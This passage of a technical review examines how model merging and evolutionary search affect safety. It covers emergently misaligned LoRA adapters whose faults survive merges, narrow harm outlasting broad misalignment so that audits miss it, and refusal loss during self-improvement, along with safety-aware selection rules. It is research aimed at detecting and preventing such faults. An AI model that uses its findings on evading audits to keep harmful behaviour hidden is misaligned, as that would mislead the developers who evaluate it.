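Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested what happens to both faults in a merge. For each of two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used one LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. A judge model rated the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but had a low alignment rating.

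They merged the medical and financial adapters of each base model. These two parents have different narrow faults but the same broad one. For comparison, they also merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one, trained on an unrelated task and scaled to match the misaligned adapter's size in each part of the network. The table shows the percentage of broad misalignment that remained.

| Weight on second adapter | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
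|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

Merging with a misaligned partner kept between 83% and 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight tested, while an equal mix with a benign partner kept about 1%.

The two kinds of merge have different baselines. When both parents are misaligned, 100% is the weighted average of their misalignment rates. If the parents gave misaligned answers 20% and 30% of the time, an equal mix that kept 95% would give them about 24% of the time. When one parent is benign, 100% appears to be the rate of the unmerged misaligned model. Using the weighted average there too would raise the Qwen figure at a weight of 0.4 from 10% to about 17%, still far below 96%.

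Simple algebra suggests why a shared fault survives. Suppose the medical adapter's change is $e + a$ and the financial adapter's is $e + b$, where $e$ is a common part that produces the broad misalignment. Their average is

$$\tfrac12(e+a) + \tfrac12(e+b) = e + \tfrac12(a+b),$$

which keeps all of $e$. With a benign partner, the merge keeps only half of $e$, and half seems to be too little to change the model's behaviour much.

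This explanation requires the parents to encode misalignment in similar ways, and medical and financial advice may be an unusually similar pair. Li and colleagues compared the directions in a model's internal activations that distinguish misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those learned from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Two broadly misaligned parents can therefore encode misalignment differently, and averaging them might then remove much of it. Zhou and Rodolà did not test such a pair.

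### Broad misalignment fades before the narrow harm

Zhou and Rodolà also measured how quickly each fault disappears when the partner is benign. To compare the faults fairly, they used two sets of eight questions, one medical and one financial, that differ only in subject. For example, one general question is how to make a quick buck, and in the financial version a financial advisor wants to make one. The medical questions were already public, and the researchers wrote the financial ones before generating any answers.

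Broad misalignment faded faster than narrow harm. In the Qwen medical model, at a mixing weight of 0.4, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the narrow harm. Someone who checked the merge only for broad misalignment might therefore approve a model that still gave bad medical advice.

For example, suppose the original model gave misaligned answers to 20% of general questions and 40% of medical ones. The merged model would give them to 2% of general questions and about 15% of medical ones. A developer who sampled 50 independent answers to general questions would have a 36% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. With 50 answers to medical questions, that chance would be less than one in a thousand.

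#### How firm the result is

The researchers compared the two faults at seven mixing weights for each of the four misaligned adapters. The narrow fault survived significantly better than the broad one in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the other six showed no significant difference. Most of those six were merges that contained very little of the benign adapter, or so much that both faults had almost disappeared.

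They then repeated the test on the two Llama models with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners. Again, 22 of 28 comparisons were significant, bringing the total to 44 of 56, with no reversals. Changing the judge's cutoffs left between 19 and 22 of the original 28 comparisons significant.

The broad fault still faded faster at all five mixing weights when the researchers merged the mathematics adapter at its natural size, so scaling the partner to match the misaligned adapter did not create the effect. The retrieval adapter, however, removed both faults even when it made up only 10% of the merge. A strongly aligned partner can therefore repair a misaligned model, but a developer can't assume that every benign partner will.

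The size of the gap also varied. When a random adapter made up a quarter of the merge, the Qwen medical model kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm, while the Qwen financial model kept 87% and 88%. The 56 comparisons all come from four adapters and eight questions of each kind, so they are not independent tests. The large sample of answers makes the results precise for these questions but can't show how well they apply to others.

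The judge seems adequate for this purpose. A second judge model agreed well with the first across 621 answers, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One human annotator reached similar agreement across 62 answers.

The main limitation is that Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRA adapters. Merging full models also changes parts that these adapters don't change, such as the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. It is unknown whether the broad fault would still fade first when full models are merged.

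#### Why the broad fault may be weaker

Zhou and Rodolà argue that the adapters store the narrow fault more redundantly than the broad one. When they deleted random entries from each misaligned adapter, without involving a second adapter, a larger share of the narrow fault survived in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 24. Deleting small entries did much less damage than deleting random ones. Keeping only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's entries preserved 74% of the broad fault and 86% of the narrow one, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

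Li and colleagues' results suggest a simpler account, in which both faults are the same tendency at different strengths. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data. After harmful fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. If merging weakens the tendency everywhere, answers to distant prompts could become harmless first, while answers to prompts close to the training data remain harmful.

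This account is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not merge any models. If it is right, merged models should stop giving harmful answers to questions at intermediate distances when the mixing weights are also intermediate. In that case, an audit of a merged model should include questions close to each parent's training data as well as general ones.

#### Merging methods

The merging method affected how much of each fault survived. The table shows percentages at a mixing weight of 0.2 with a benign partner.

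| Method | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 | 70 | 44 | 69 |
| DARE | 56 | 76 | 43 | 69 |
| TIES | 26 | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| DARE with TIES | 39 | 59 | 33 | 49 |

TIES removed the most misalignment, but not selectively. It weakened both faults, and it can also destroy useful skills, as it did with harm grading in the small Gemma model.

### An ability that no merge recreated

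Zhou and Rodolà also asked whether merging can produce an ability that both parents largely lack. They used activation oracles, adapters that let one language model answer questions about another model's internal activations. One parent learned to classify activations, and the other learned to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle trained on both tasks together.

The oracles had to extract a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of them had been trained on. Neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, but the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge achieved 53% of the joint oracle's success rate on this task and 84% of its trained classification ability.

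A weighted merge can produce only weighted combinations of its parents' changes. On Qwen3-8B, the best such combination accounted for 37% of the squared length of the joint oracle's change, and using separate weights for each part of the network raised this only to 40%. With only the remaining part of the change, the model found no secret words. But as the researchers added that part back to the best combination, the success rate rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

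An evolutionary search over fixed parents faces the same limit if it only adjusts mixing weights. By analogy, it may be less likely than joint training to create a new fault that depends on learning two tasks together. But this evidence covers only one ability in one family of adapters, and it doesn't show that merging safe parents is always safe. Averaging can also cause damage itself, as in the Qwen merges that scored slightly below both parents on ToxiGen.

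### Earlier evidence on shared and unshared traits

Before anyone tested merging on emergently misaligned models, researchers had observed that it can keep traits the parent models share and remove traits they don't. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained small language models to judge whether film reviews were positive, and taught each model a different shortcut, such as giving a positive label whenever a certain artificial word appeared. Averaging six of these models almost completely removed the shortcuts and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. When two models shared a shortcut, the average kept it with only a small loss.

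The same study tested social bias by averaging a classifier biased by authors' gender with one biased by their age. The difference in predictions fell from 0.185 to 0.063 between age groups and from 0.122 to 0.047 between genders. These are the most favourable figures, because the researchers chose a different mixing weight for each bias. Averaging also gives each model some of the other's bias.

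The clearest results concern memorised text. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, and 1,000 of those articles were the same for every copy. They measured memorisation with a ratio that is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more.

| Model | Articles seen by one copy | Articles seen by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned copy | 0.22 | 0.22 |
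| Average of two | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 |

As the number of copies grew, the averaged model lost more of the articles that only one copy was trained on but almost none of the shared ones. The researchers warn that merging can remove a fault only if the models don't share it.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, found a similar pattern in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. They swapped 25% of the preference labels in the training data, marking the worse answer as the better one. A reward model made by averaging several models' weights memorised fewer of these wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' outputs.

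They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. Suppose each training run learns a feature with probability $p$. Averaging the outputs of many models (an ensemble) gives the feature a strength proportional to $p$. Averaging their weights scales the feature by $p$ in each layer, so its strength is proportional to $p^2$ with two layers and $p^L$ with $L$ layers. A quirk that 20% of runs learn would have a strength of 0.2 in the ensemble but 0.04 in the two-layer weight average, while a feature that every run learns would keep its full strength in both.

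If only one of two parents has a fault, the same reasoning predicts that merging leaves the fault at 25% of its original strength in a two-layer network and less than 1% in a seven-layer network. That could help explain why an equal mix with a benign adapter removed nearly all the broad misalignment, although real networks are much more complicated than this model.

In Ramé and colleagues' main experiment, a language model trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. But they note that if every reward model gives higher scores to long summaries, the average probably will too.

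### Populations bred from one ancestor

These results suggest a problem for methods that repeatedly copy or merge the best models. Members of such a population may inherit the same faults from a common ancestor, and averaging them will not remove those faults. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above bred a population from a faulty ancestor and then merged its members.

Harmful behaviour and other faults in a common ancestor can survive averaging just as well as its refusals do, and for the same reason, unless later changes counteract those faults.

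A fault that appears later can also spread to every model, because copying the best member's weights copies its faults along with its skills. Suppose a fault that doesn't affect the score first appears in one of eight models, and copying continues until all the models descend from one of those eight. The fault then has a one in eight chance of ending up in every model and otherwise disappears. A fault that raises the score has a better chance.

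Averaging early could remove a fault that averaging later would preserve. Suppose ten models are averaged with equal weights and some carry the same inherited fault. If the others acted like the benign adapter in the Qwen experiment, the average would keep about 1% of the fault with five carriers, 37% with seven and 78% with nine. These figures are rough, because the unrelated changes in several models without the fault would partly cancel out and might weaken it less than one benign adapter does.

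More varied ancestors would help, but weight averaging limits the choice to models that share their pretraining. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that merges tend to succeed when fine-tuning has changed the parents in similar ways, so choosing parents that merge well may also favour parents with the same faults.

The closest direct test of shared ancestry used ensembles, which can combine models from different pretraining runs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and made five reward models from each. They used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices, which suggests they shared errors.

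A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ones picked without a reward model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Five reward models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and five from different runs reached 90%. Sharing a pretraining run therefore removed more than half of the benefit of using five models.

Models with different ancestors can still share a fault if they learned from the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs, and the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. The reward models had all learned from the same preferences and made similar mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

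Researchers could test the inherited case by fine-tuning eight copies of a misaligned medical model on unrelated harmless tasks and averaging the results. For comparison, they could average eight models fine-tuned from the original model before it became misaligned, with only one of the eight also trained on bad medical advice. They would need to test each model before averaging, because harmless fine-tuning might weaken the misalignment by itself. If the argument is right, the first average should be about as misaligned as the models that went into it, while the second should lose most of the misalignment found in its one badly trained model.

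## Experiments that add safety to the fitness function

A developer who wants a search to preserve refusals can add a safety term, which rewards safe behaviour, to the fitness function. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* by running the same evolutionary searches with and without safety data. Later work on safer merging, such as *LED-Merging* (2025) and SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues), changes the merging method rather than the score. As of December 2026, no direct replication of the 2024 experiment appears to exist, so the case for safety terms in merge searches rests largely on that study.

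### How the researchers scored the merges

Hammoud and colleagues merged a safety-trained general model with one or two less safe expert models. Their score used two sets of 1,000 questions with reference answers. For the safety set, an uncensored language model wrote harmful requests on topics such as terrorism and financial crime. Every parent model responded to each request, and a judge model, Llama Guard 2, identified the refusals. The researchers used one random refusal as the reference answer and discarded any request that no parent refused. For the domain set, each expert model wrote and answered questions about its own subject.

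The score measured how improbable a merged model found the reference answers, so lower values were better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{merge}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the domain answers, which the researchers set to 0.3. Suppose merge A has a safety loss of 0.8 and a domain loss of 1.5, while merge B has losses of 1.0 and 1.2. Their combined scores are 1.25 and 1.36, so a safety-aware search selects A, while a search that uses only the domain answers selects B.

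CMA-ES, the algorithm that Akiba and colleagues used, searched over the merging settings for 100 steps. The researchers then gave the merged models 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection. In the table, safety is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe, and accuracy is the average score on multiple-choice tests in the expert's field. "Grid search" means the researchers tried 9 settings for TIES and 10 for SLERP, and kept the merge with the best accuracy.

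| Model | Biology, safety | Biology, accuracy | Science, safety | Science, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent (Llama 3 or Mistral) | 97.9 | 68.9 | 91.5 | 49.6 |
| Expert parent (OpenBioLLM or MAmmoTH) | 48.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
| TIES, grid search | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 53.7 |
| TIES, domain-only evolution | 79.8 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| TIES, safety-aware evolution | 96.0 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
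| SLERP, grid search | 82.3 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 53.7 |
| SLERP, domain-only evolution | 86.0 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| SLERP, safety-aware evolution | 90.7 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 54.0 |

Adding safety data to the TIES search for a biology model cut unsafe answers from about 350 to about 70 out of 1,733. Llama 3 itself gave 36. Sampling error in the safety scores is about one percentage point or less, so the choice of prompts can't explain a drop this large. Accuracy rose slightly, and DARE-TIES gave almost the same results as TIES.

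The researchers also merged three parents: Mistral (91.6% safe), WizardMath (80.0%) and MAmmoTH (65.0%). With TIES, domain-only evolution produced a model that was 49.1% safe, which is lower than any of the parents. Safety-aware evolution reached 76.6%, still 15 points below Mistral.

The safety term therefore worked much better in some merges than in others. Measured from the safest parent, it removed about 90% of the safety loss in the biology merge, 65% in the three-parent merge and 55% in the science merge. A safer science model was possible, but the score didn't require it. Each merge started from the general parent, Mistral, and added some of the expert's changes, so adding very little would have given a model with roughly Mistral's safety and its lower accuracy.

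### Did selecting for skill cause the loss?

The grid search is evidence against simply concluding that selecting for biology made the model unsafe and that the safety term prevented this. It selected directly for accuracy and produced a more accurate biology model than domain-only evolution did, yet its TIES merge was 89.3% safe, compared with 79.8% for domain-only evolution. In the three-parent experiment, the grid search with TIES was 76.5% safe, practically the same as safety-aware evolution.

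The grid search had fewer candidates to choose from, so any side effects of selection should have been smaller. It also seems to have picked its winner using the same tests that the researchers report, which would inflate its accuracy a little. Neither point explains why domain-only evolution did worse than the grid search in the domain it was selected for. With three parents and TIES, domain-only evolution scored 56.2% on a science reasoning test and 73.2% on a common-sense test, compared with 59.2% and 74.8% for the grid search.

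The domain data is a more likely cause. The expert models generated the reference answers, so a merged model scored higher for resembling an expert, even in ways unrelated to correctness. The experts were also the less safe parents, and this score can move the search towards them even when that doesn't improve accuracy.

The researchers' test with real data supports part of this explanation. They replaced the expert's biology questions with questions from the validation sets of existing benchmarks, and generated answers as before. Domain-only evolution produced a model that was 89.7% safe, almost the same as the grid search. Safety-aware evolution reached 96.2% with the same questions, and both models had an accuracy of 73.8%. Better questions alone therefore closed about 60% of the original 16.2-point safety gap between the two methods. The remaining 6.5 points are the best estimate of what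 the safety term adds in this merge when the domain data are good.

Other results also suggest that the domain score matters as much as the search. LM-Cocktail weights parent models by how well each predicts the reference answers, without searching over merged models. Using only domain data, it produced a biology model with 92.6% safety and 74.1% accuracy. Adding safety data raised safety to 94.1%.

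The study does not report the average safety of the candidates in each search, so it can't separate the effect of selection from that of merging. Merging alone can greatly reduce safety. Hammoud and colleagues tested a public merge of seven models, made with DARE. Users had downloaded it more than 3,000 times. Its parents were between 61.8% and 93.0% safe, but the merge was 53.0% safe.

### Changing the weight, the data and the length of the search

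In the biology search with TIES, the researchers also varied $\alpha$, the weight given to domain answers in the score. Safety and accuracy changed little for values up to 0.5. Even at $\alpha = 0$, where the score counted only refusals, accuracy remained competitive, which suggests that most reasonable mixtures of these two parents were good at biology. At $\alpha = 1$, safety fell to 88.9% and accuracy was 73.4%, so giving more weight to the domain answers did not improve accuracy.

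Safety was 95.6% with 200 questions in each set, 93.0% with 500 and 96.0% with 1,000. There is no obvious reason why 500 questions should be worse than 200, so differences of about 3 points between searches may be noise. Safety was 95.7% with 50 search steps, 96.0% with 100, 97.3% with 200 and 96.3% with 300, while accuracy was 73.2%, 73.6%, 72.2% and 72.8%. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that longer searches favour safety over accuracy, but these differences may also be noise, and neither score changes steadily enough to establish a trend.

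### What the safety score could miss

Llama Guard 2 both filtered the reference refusals and graded the final answers. If it wrongly accepts some kind of harmful answer, answers of that kind can enter the safety data as "refusals" and also pass the final test. A different judge, or people reading a sample of the answers, would have been a better check.

The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, and the accuracy tests might not reveal it. The software they used normally grades multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model that refuses to answer in conversation can still score well.

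Among the Gemma merges that Choudhary and colleagues made with the full training data, the DARE-TIES merge would rank first on a score based only on refusals, despite its many unwarranted refusals. The linear merge would rank first if the score averaged refusal of jailbreaks with compliance on harmless prompts, but even this better score would not reveal the loss of harm grading.

Finally, the method needs at least one safe parent. If no parent refuses a request, the researchers' procedure discards that request, so the score does not cover the requests on which all the parents fail.

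### Weighted sums, floors and Pareto fronts

A developer who measures both accuracy and safety still needs a rule for choosing between merges. Three common rules are a weighted sum, a safety floor (a minimum that every candidate must meet) and a Pareto front. The table applies them to Hammoud and colleagues' TIES merges for biology.

| Merge | Accuracy | Safety | Equally weighted average | Meets a floor of 95% | On the Pareto front |
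|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 74.1 | 89.3 | 81.7 | No | Yes |
| Domain-only evolution | 73.2 | 79.8 | 76.5 | No | No |
| Safety-aware evolution | 73.6 | 96.0 | 84.8 | Yes | Yes |

A developer who selects on accuracy alone would choose the grid-search merge. Requiring a safety score of at least 95% leaves only the safety-aware merge. Any weighted sum of the two scores also ranks the safety-aware merge first, unless the developer values one point of accuracy more than about 13 points of safety. No sensible rule would choose the domain-only merge because it is dominated, meaning that another merge is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

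#### Weighted sums

The effect of a weighted sum depends on how much each score varies. Accuracy differs by less than a point between these merges and safety by 16, so equal weights rank them almost entirely by safety. If the merges had similar safety and very different accuracy, the same weights would rank them mostly by accuracy.

The normal model used earlier to predict the effect of selection also shows how much a safety term should cost. Measure ability and safety in standard deviations, let $r$ be their correlation, and rank candidates by ability plus $w$ times safety. If both measurements are exact, the winner's expected safety changes by

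$$\kappa_n\,\sigma_S\,\frac{r+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2+2wr}},$$

and the gain in ability is the gain from selecting on ability alone multiplied by

$$\frac{1+wr}{\sqrt{1+w^2+2wr}} .$$

Suppose $r = -0.2$, the standard deviation in refusal rate is 5 points, and there are 1,000 candidates. With no safety term, the refusal rate falls by 3.2 points. With $w = 0.2$, it doesn't change on average, and the developer keeps 98% of the gain in ability. With $w = 0.5$, it rises by 4.7 points, and the developer keeps 88% of the gain. Adding a safety term therefore loses little of the gain in ability when ability and safety conflict only weakly and the candidates vary in both.

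Weighted sums can also miss useful compromises. For example, another biology merge might have 73.8% accuracy and 91.0% safety. Neither the grid-search merge nor the safety-aware merge dominates it. But it lies below the straight line between them on a graph of accuracy against safety, so for any choice of weights, one of those two merges has a higher weighted sum. Researchers call this part of the front non-convex. A developer who needed at least 90% safety and as much accuracy as possible would want the new merge, and could select it by setting a safety floor of 90%.

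#### Safety floors

A safety floor suits developers who know the minimum safety score they need. But a model gains no fitness by exceeding the floor, so if accuracy and safety conflict, the winning model will tend to score just above it.

Luck makes this problem worse, because a model that falls short of the safety floor can still pass the test. Suppose a developer tests each candidate on 200 harmful requests and requires 95% refusals. A model whose true refusal rate is 94% will still pass about a third of the time. If a search contains hundreds of such models, many will pass, and the most accurate of them may win. The developer should therefore test the winner on new requests or set the floor above the refusal rate it needs.

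### Keeping several trade-offs with NSGA-II

Developers don't have to choose a rule before the search. NSGA-II, short for Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II, keeps a population of candidates with different trade-offs. Each generation has three steps:

1. Put all candidates that no other candidate dominates in rank 1. Set them aside, find the best of the remainder in the same way for rank 2, and continue.
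2. Fill the next generation from rank 1 downwards.
3. If only part of a rank fits, keep its extremes and then the candidates with the most space around them.

The remaining candidates become parents for the next generation. In the table of TIES merges, the grid-search and safety-aware merges have rank 1 and the domain-only merge has rank 2.

Step 3 measures space by crowding distance. For each score, this divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours by that score's range across the whole rank, then adds up the results. In Hammoud and colleagues' biology experiment, four merges are on the Pareto front across all the merging methods.

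| Merge | Accuracy | Safety | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLERP, safety-aware | 74.2 | 90.7 | Extreme |
| LM-Cocktail, domain data only | 74.1 | 92.6 | 1.13 |
| LM-Cocktail, with safety data | 74.0 | 94.1 | 1.40 |
| DARE-TIES, safety-aware | 73.8 | 96.1 | Extreme |

If NSGA-II could keep only three models, it would drop the LM-Cocktail merge made with domain data only. Accuracy varies by only 0.4 points along this front while safety varies by 5.4, so a developer could choose a much safer model and lose very little accuracy.

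*MERGE³* also allows searches with NSGA-II, but its objectives are task scores rather than refusals. The Bayesian search by Agarwal and colleagues also optimizes task scores. *Merge and Guide* (2025) argues that a Pareto front is better than a single merged model when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

NSGA-II has no built-in minimum for safety. By design, it keeps the most capable candidate on the front, however unsafe, and can use it as a parent. Whoever chooses the final model must still judge how much safety is enough. Song and Zheng also note that any search of this kind depends on the quality of its fitness function.

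### Adapters evolved for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that include safety or robustness in selection. One version of population-based training, MO-PBT, selects for both accuracy and resistance to inputs designed to cause errors. The system most similar to safety-aware merging evolves LoRA adapters for three aspects of alignment.

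In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) started with 32 small random adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and evolved them for 50 generations with NSGA-II. In each generation, all the adapters answered the same 256 prompts. A reward model scored helpfulness, the judge model Llama Guard 3 scored harmlessness, and 100 questions about common misconceptions measured honesty. New adapters came from random changes and from mixing two existing ones. A separate archive kept good adapters with different combinations of the three scores.

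The researchers compared this with CMA-ES on a weighted sum, which gave helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and the other two scores 0.3 each. They also compared it with gradient-based training on human preferences, including ORPO. The table gives medians over 30 runs, in percent.

| Method | Safe answers | Agreement with human preferences | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, weighted sum | 88.8 | 74.0 | 51.1 |
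| ORPO, gradient training | 89.7 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| EvoPref | 91.2 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| EvoPref, adapter chosen for safety | 93.8 | 74.8 | 54.9 |

EvoPref and the weighted sum differ in safety by 12 of the 500 adversarial prompts, and a higher weight on harmlessness might have removed that difference. The adapter chosen for safety did better still. On HarmBench, which the search did not use, 91.2% of its answers were safe, compared with 86.4% for ORPO. This is evidence that the gain was not limited to prompts resembling those used for selection.

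As in the merging study, however, the main safety test used the same judge model as the fitness function. The 817 questions in the honesty test also included the 100 used for selection. The comparison leaves out the original Mistral model, so it doesn't show whether evolution made the model safer or only preserved more safety than the alternatives.

Among the archived adapters, helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67. This overstates the conflict between them, so it isn't a reliable estimate of $r$, which can't be derived from theory. The archive favours adapters that no others dominate, and among these an improvement in one score usually means a loss in another. A random sample of adapters could have a much weaker correlation.

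Descriptions of the experiment also conflict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes EvoPref as 200 generations of adapters for Llama-3-8B, selected for reward and behavioural diversity, with no separate objective for harmlessness. Either two experiments share the name or one description is wrong, so the results need independent confirmation.

### Rewarded soups

A developer can also get a range of trade-offs without an evolutionary search. Ramé and colleagues introduced one such method, the rewarded soup, in 2023. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a model for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and takes a weighted average of the copies. Changing the weights gives a series of models, from very cautious to very helpful. The developer can test a few of them and choose one by any of the rules above. Selection pressure is weak because the candidates lie on a path that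 the developer fixed in advance.

*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab et al., 2026) identifies limits to this approach. A single $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, although the best mixture for a harmless question may be wrong for a dangerous one. It also applies to every layer, which rules out models that take some layers mostly from one expert and others mostly from another. The mixing weight is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. On a summarisation task, setting $\lambda$ equal to the user's stated preferences lost up to 24.7% of the attainable benefit.

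Their alternative keeps all the experts loaded and evolves a small network that sets how much each expert contributes in each layer. Selection favours networks that add the most to the hypervolume of the Pareto front. The researchers report better trade-offs than other adjustable methods on all three tasks.

They also score every generation on new prompts, which reduces the winner's curse. Their analysis bounds the chance that a candidate with a real disadvantage survives $T$ generations through luck at $\rho^T$, where $\rho$ is below 1. If $\rho$ were 0.5, that chance would be at most 0.1% after ten generations. The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the training data, and the researchers say it excludes adversarial ones. This matters for safety because the mixture of experts now depends on the prompt, so a jailbreak might change the mixture as well as the answer.

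### Evolving the software around a model

A related experiment allows a closer comparison of selection rules, although it neither merges models nor changes their weights. An agent harness is the software around a language model, including its instructions, tools and checking procedures. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses for a programming agent while keeping the model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, fixed. "Safety" here means secure code. Each program had to pass its functional tests and resist a known attack, so the scores came from running the code rather than from a judge model.

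Their method uses a Tchebycheff score, which looks at the objective that is furthest from its best known value:

$$g(H) = \max_j \lambda_j\,\lvert z_j^* - f_j(H)\rvert .$$

Here $f_j(H)$ is harness $H$'s score on objective $j$, $z_j^*$ is the best score found so far on that objective, and $\lambda_j$ is a weight. Lower values are better. For the biology merges, with equal weights, the grid-search merge matches the best accuracy but falls 6.7 points short on safety, so its value is 3.35. The safety-aware merge matches the best safety score and falls 0.5 points short on accuracy, so its value is 0.25 and it is selected. Unlike with a weighted sum, a gain in one objective can't offset a large loss in the other. This method can also select from non-convex parts of a Pareto front.

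The researchers compared selection rules on 30 tasks, the same ones they used for evolution. The table gives percentages.

| Selection rule | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Security floor | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Tchebycheff | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

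The floor improved security only a little, as expected, because candidates aren't rewarded for exceeding it. A higher floor might have done better. The Tchebycheff rule did best, but its lead over the weighted sum in the last column is only two tasks. The paper describes the figures as means of three runs, yet each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 30, which would be unlikely if the runs had differed much.

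Tchebycheff selection was only one reason for the method's success. The method also separates general components from task-specific ones and chooses which components to use for each task. With Tchebycheff selection but without those two features, 63.3% of programs were both functional and secure.

Selecting for functionality alone did not harm security on these tasks. The researchers report that better harnesses often improved both, so there was little conflict between the two goals. The safety term mainly kept the search working on security.

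Security improved much less on unfamiliar tasks. In the main comparison, Harmony Harness raised security by 36.6 points on the tasks used for evolution but by only 20.0 on tasks with unfamiliar types of vulnerability. A competing method that combined both objectives into one reward gained 20.0 points on the original tasks and nothing on the unfamiliar ones. On a second benchmark, the gains fell from 21.4 to 10.7 points for Harmony Harness and from 10.7 to 3.6 for the competing method. If merge searches behave similarly, a refusal rate measured on the kind of request used for selection will overstate the safety gained on other kinds.

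### Safety terms during gradient-based self-improvement

Population-based training alternates selection with gradient updates, and the updates can change the safety of every model at once. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measured such changes in language models that train on problems they generate themselves. This training involves no population and no selection between models, although the paper calls it evolution.

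The researchers trained three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families for 500 steps, using two self-improvement methods. Refusal rates on 520 harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. The models trained on reasoning problems, and nothing in the objective rewarded harmful answers.

They then compared two ways of protecting refusals. The direct way was to add a reward from a model that penalises unsafe answers. This reduced the loss of refusals but also reduced the improvement in reasoning. The alternative was to anchor internal features, meaning patterns of activity inside the network. The researchers identified the 1% to 2% of features that contributed most to refusals and penalised training for changing them:

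$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} .$$

Training maximises this quantity, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for reasoning and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$ measures how far the chosen features have moved. Switching those features off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while altering the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The chosen features therefore influence refusal but do not fully account for it.

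With anchoring, refusal rates stayed above 95% and reasoning improved about as much as without it. In a longer run of 5,000 steps, a Gemma model ended with a refusal rate of 95.8% with anchoring and 61.2% with ordinary training. Its reasoning scores were 45.4% and 45.8%, respectively.

These results have a drawback and some inconsistencies. The researchers report keeping over-refusal below 18%, which could still mean refusing more than one harmless request in six. They give the anchoring weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and in their own tests low weights protected refusals poorly. They also report exactly the same final refusal rate, 69.85%, for two different models after ordinary training.

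If the decline is close to as large as reported, adding safety only to the selection step would not be enough. Suppose eight models train in parallel and lose about 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing the safest of the eight would recover only about 4 points, even with a perfect safety test. Preventing the rest of the loss would require changing the training itself, such as by adding a safety reward, anchoring or examples of refusals.
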